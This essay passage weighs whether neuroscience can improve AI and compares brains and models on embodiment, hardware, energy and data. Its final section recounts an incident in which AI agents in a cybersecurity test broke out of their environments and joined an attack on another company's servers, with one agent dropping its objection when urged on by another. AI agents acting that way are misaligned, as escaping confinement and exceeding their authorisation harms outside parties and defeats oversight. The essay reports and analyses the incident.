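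Pretraining gives AI a starting point, as evolution does for animals, so AI doesn't learn everything from a blank slate. But the two processes produce different things. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up more than 1,000 times as much space as the human genome. The model can therefore store facts in great detail, while the genome has to pass on a way of growing a learner. Pretraining also has no equivalent of the millions of years of natural selection against animals that moved badly, so predicting text probably wouldn't give a robot the balance of a colt.

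Zador and 26 colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" in 2023 to measure that kind of ability. Turing's original test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. The new one compares an artificial animal with the real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump from tree to tree. They hoped that such tests would push AI towards the skills that animals share, and that a machine with those skills would be a better starting point for human-level intelligence.

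The test would be useful whatever one thinks of biology, but a machine could pass it without biological methods. In 2023 an autonomous drone beat human champions at drone racing, using a network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. A machine that failed the test might need more practice rather than more biological detail.

### Copying the body, the cells and the hardware

In 2025, the US National Science Foundation convened a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. Fellous and colleagues used it to argue that scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps in AI: it handles the physical world badly, stops learning once it is deployed, and wastes energy and data. Brains evolved to solve these problems. They also argue that AI's major leaps came from neuroscience, so researchers should look there for the next one.

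The historical premise overstates neuroscience's role in AI. Neither the transformer's attention, which the paper counts among these leaps, nor backpropagation came mainly from neuroscience. The three gaps are real, but this history doesn't show that neuroscience is the most likely source of solutions.

In the workshop report, Fellous and colleagues argue that general intelligence probably requires a body, because the only undisputed intelligent agents have one. This is weak evidence, since those agents also share traits that intelligence may not require, such as sleeping and having blood. They also allow that language models may already show "simulated" rather than "actual" general intelligence. Unless someone specifies a difference in what the two can do, no experiment could test whether the actual kind requires a body.

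The argument is stronger for particular skills. A body can take over part of the brain's work, as tendons do when they store energy in one step and release it in the next. Bing Brunton, who builds models of the fruit fly, adds in her statement that the nervous system evolved together with the body it controls. In people, a reflex keeps the eyes steady within about 10 milliseconds of a head movement, too fast for the cortex to be involved. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days. Fellous and colleagues would organise robots in a similar way, with fast controllers that engineers can prove safe and slower ones that learn. This design borrows an arrangement with a clear purpose, and it doesn't require artificial neurons to resemble real ones.

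Some participants believe that even language requires a body. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Foundation asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. Michael Stryker of the University of California, San Francisco, writes that language models have no model of the world. That claim is too strong, because researchers have found in these models representations of places, dates and the positions of pieces on a game board. Paton is right that reading about eggs doesn't teach a robot how hard to squeeze one. But a model can reason correctly about heavy objects without having lifted any, so bodily experience seems to matter more for some uses of a word than for others.

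Others want to copy more kinds of cell. Quanta Magazine suggested that the brain's enormous variety of cells could show engineers how to improve AI. The report's analysis of the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats lists exploring them all, including glia and chemical signals, as an opportunity. Under weaknesses, it notes that neuromodulators and several other components are very hard to simulate. Neuromodulators are still the most promising candidates because they help determine when and how much the brain learns, and a model that learned continuously would also need a way to control this. The workshop's group on learning sensibly advised engineers to start with an idea of why a brain structure helps, instead of copying it for its own sake.

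The participants disagreed most openly about hardware. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories says "the days of weak brain-inspiration are over" because new wiring maps and brain-scale machines now let researchers discard bad ideas. Tobi Delbruck, who has spent decades building neuromorphic sensors, writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". Digital chips kept improving, and he now hopes for sparse computing in ordinary phones and robots. The results so far fit Delbruck's view better. IBM's NorthPole chip, for example, saved a great deal of energy without using spikes.

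Jason Eshraghian of the University of California, Santa Cruz, writes that good ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't suit the graphics chips that everyone uses. This could well be true, but a bad idea would fail on graphics chips too, so researchers who believe it need to build the right chip and show a gain.

Fellous and colleagues acknowledge that their field lacks theory, has too few visible success stories and can't match industry's resources, and that most AI researchers don't care about neuroscience. They also fear that the current approach could spread so quickly that it leaves no room for theirs. In a separate analysis, students and postdocs worried about funding, visas and the loss of talent to industry. These concerns are reasons to fund alternatives in case the current approach stalls, but they don't make it more likely to stall.

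A more radical group questions whether brains compute at all. In The Transmitter's panel discussion *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether "computation" is the right word for what brains do. The doubters' best-known example is the steam engine governor, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder described in 1995. It has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. If the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve. The governor controls the speed without measuring it as a number, comparing it with a target or following a step-by-step procedure.

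If the brain works like an engine governor, it may have no algorithm for the programme of Hassabis and colleagues to copy. Computers might still be able to do what brains do, since a digital controller can regulate an engine as well as a governor can, and a proof is valid regardless of what found it. Whether the brain runs an algorithm matters more for energy use than for what computers can do. Alexander Ororbia of the Rochester Institute of Technology argues that a living thing's computation can't be separated from its body, and engineers who agree would use a chip's physics to compute directly instead of simulating the process.

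### What AI could do by late 2026

AI's success in mathematics counts against the view that advanced reasoning requires a body or realistic neurons. Fellous and colleagues acknowledge that language models now solve open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a startup's system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a major problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. The system used an unreleased model from Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, such models contain no spikes, dendrites or neuromodulators.

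Models still make mistakes in visual perception, however. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly changed questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

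This fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that tasks people find easy are hard for computers. But Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. The exam also doesn't show that copying the visual system would help. AI has borrowed more from the cortex for vision than for anything else, and engineers later improved computer vision by dropping part of what they had borrowed.

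Robots are also advancing without much new biology. Fellous and colleagues write that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. By April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had already narrowed that gap with a transformer and more varied training data. Its robots put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they were slow and made mistakes.

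Whether a brain uses less energy than an AI model depends heavily on what one counts. Fellous and colleagues put the training of a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the same electricity would run some 14,000 brains for those 20 years. But a company trains a model once, and many people then use it. Divided among 100 million users, the training comes to 0.5 kilowatt-hours each, about what one brain uses in a day. Answering questions takes additional energy. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. A model may well use less energy to produce a page of text than a person's brain would. Long tasks for AI agents take far more. The brain's efficiency is most worth imitating in small devices, because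 a robot or a pair of glasses has far less power available than a data centre.

The gap in data is harder to explain away. A child hears roughly 100 million words by age 13, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many. Yann LeCun has argued that this comparison ignores what children see. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all that text. But blind children also learn to talk from a normal amount of speech, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

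Children show that language can be learned efficiently, and in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition described in The Transmitter, teams train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries used an improved version of a standard transformer and outscored some models trained on vastly more text. The competition's tests were mostly about grammar. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text from simple to complex, but most of them gained little, and so far imitating children has helped less than ordinary engineering.

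### Borrowing the brain's motives

Some researchers now look to the brain for ways to make AI safer rather than more capable. Zador's *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their separate environments. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, then went back to work when another urged it on. In Zador's terms, the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care, because the knowledge didn't change what they did.

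He thinks the brain suggests a remedy, because a few basic wants keep control over a much larger system that thinks and learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how this might work. The cortex and other regions learn throughout life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem follow rules, mostly fixed by evolution, that control what the rest of the brain learns from and when. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses hunger as an example in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. When an animal is undernourished, its innate circuits produce the feeling of hunger and begin to reward the cortex for finding food, without having to specify how to find it.

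Language models, by contrast, learn most of what they know before developers train them to be helpful and harmless. Zador considers that late training superficial and easy to undo. Ali Minai of the University of Cincinnati makes a similar point in his statement for Fellous and colleagues. People acquire their values throughout childhood, and he wants developers to build agents that are cooperative by nature from the start, more like dogs than wolves.

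Human behavior is less reassuring than this suggests. People on hunger strike refuse food for weeks because of a belief, so the thinking system can overrule even a very strong want. Human motives also don't reliably prevent people from acting as the agents did. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Many objected, but in the first published version 26 of the 40 continued to the highest voltage when the experimenter urged them on. An AI with human motives might have joined the attack too. Developers would need to know which motives make people refuse, and neuroscientists can't yet tell them.

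*NeuroAI for AI safety* sets out seven broader plans, including detailed simulations of the brain, artificial senses that are as hard to fool as real ones, and the use of brain recordings to adjust AI models. Some would take many years, and anything that reveals how the brain learns could also help developers build more powerful AI.

Sceptics in AI safety object that ideas from neuroscience account for a shrinking share of what makes AI work, while scaling up simple systems has gone better than almost anyone expected. They would rather study the models that companies build. Their argument is a good reason to expect the next advances in capability to come from outside neuroscience, but it is less decisive for safety, because scaling has not made models reliably controllable.

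In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) expects the trend to end. He believes human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm differs from large language models and is more powerful. A machine that learns this way would need motives, and understanding the ones that make people kind would help. If language models reach human-level intelligence first, his findings will be useful only if they also apply to systems with nothing like a hypothalamus, which nobody has yet shown.
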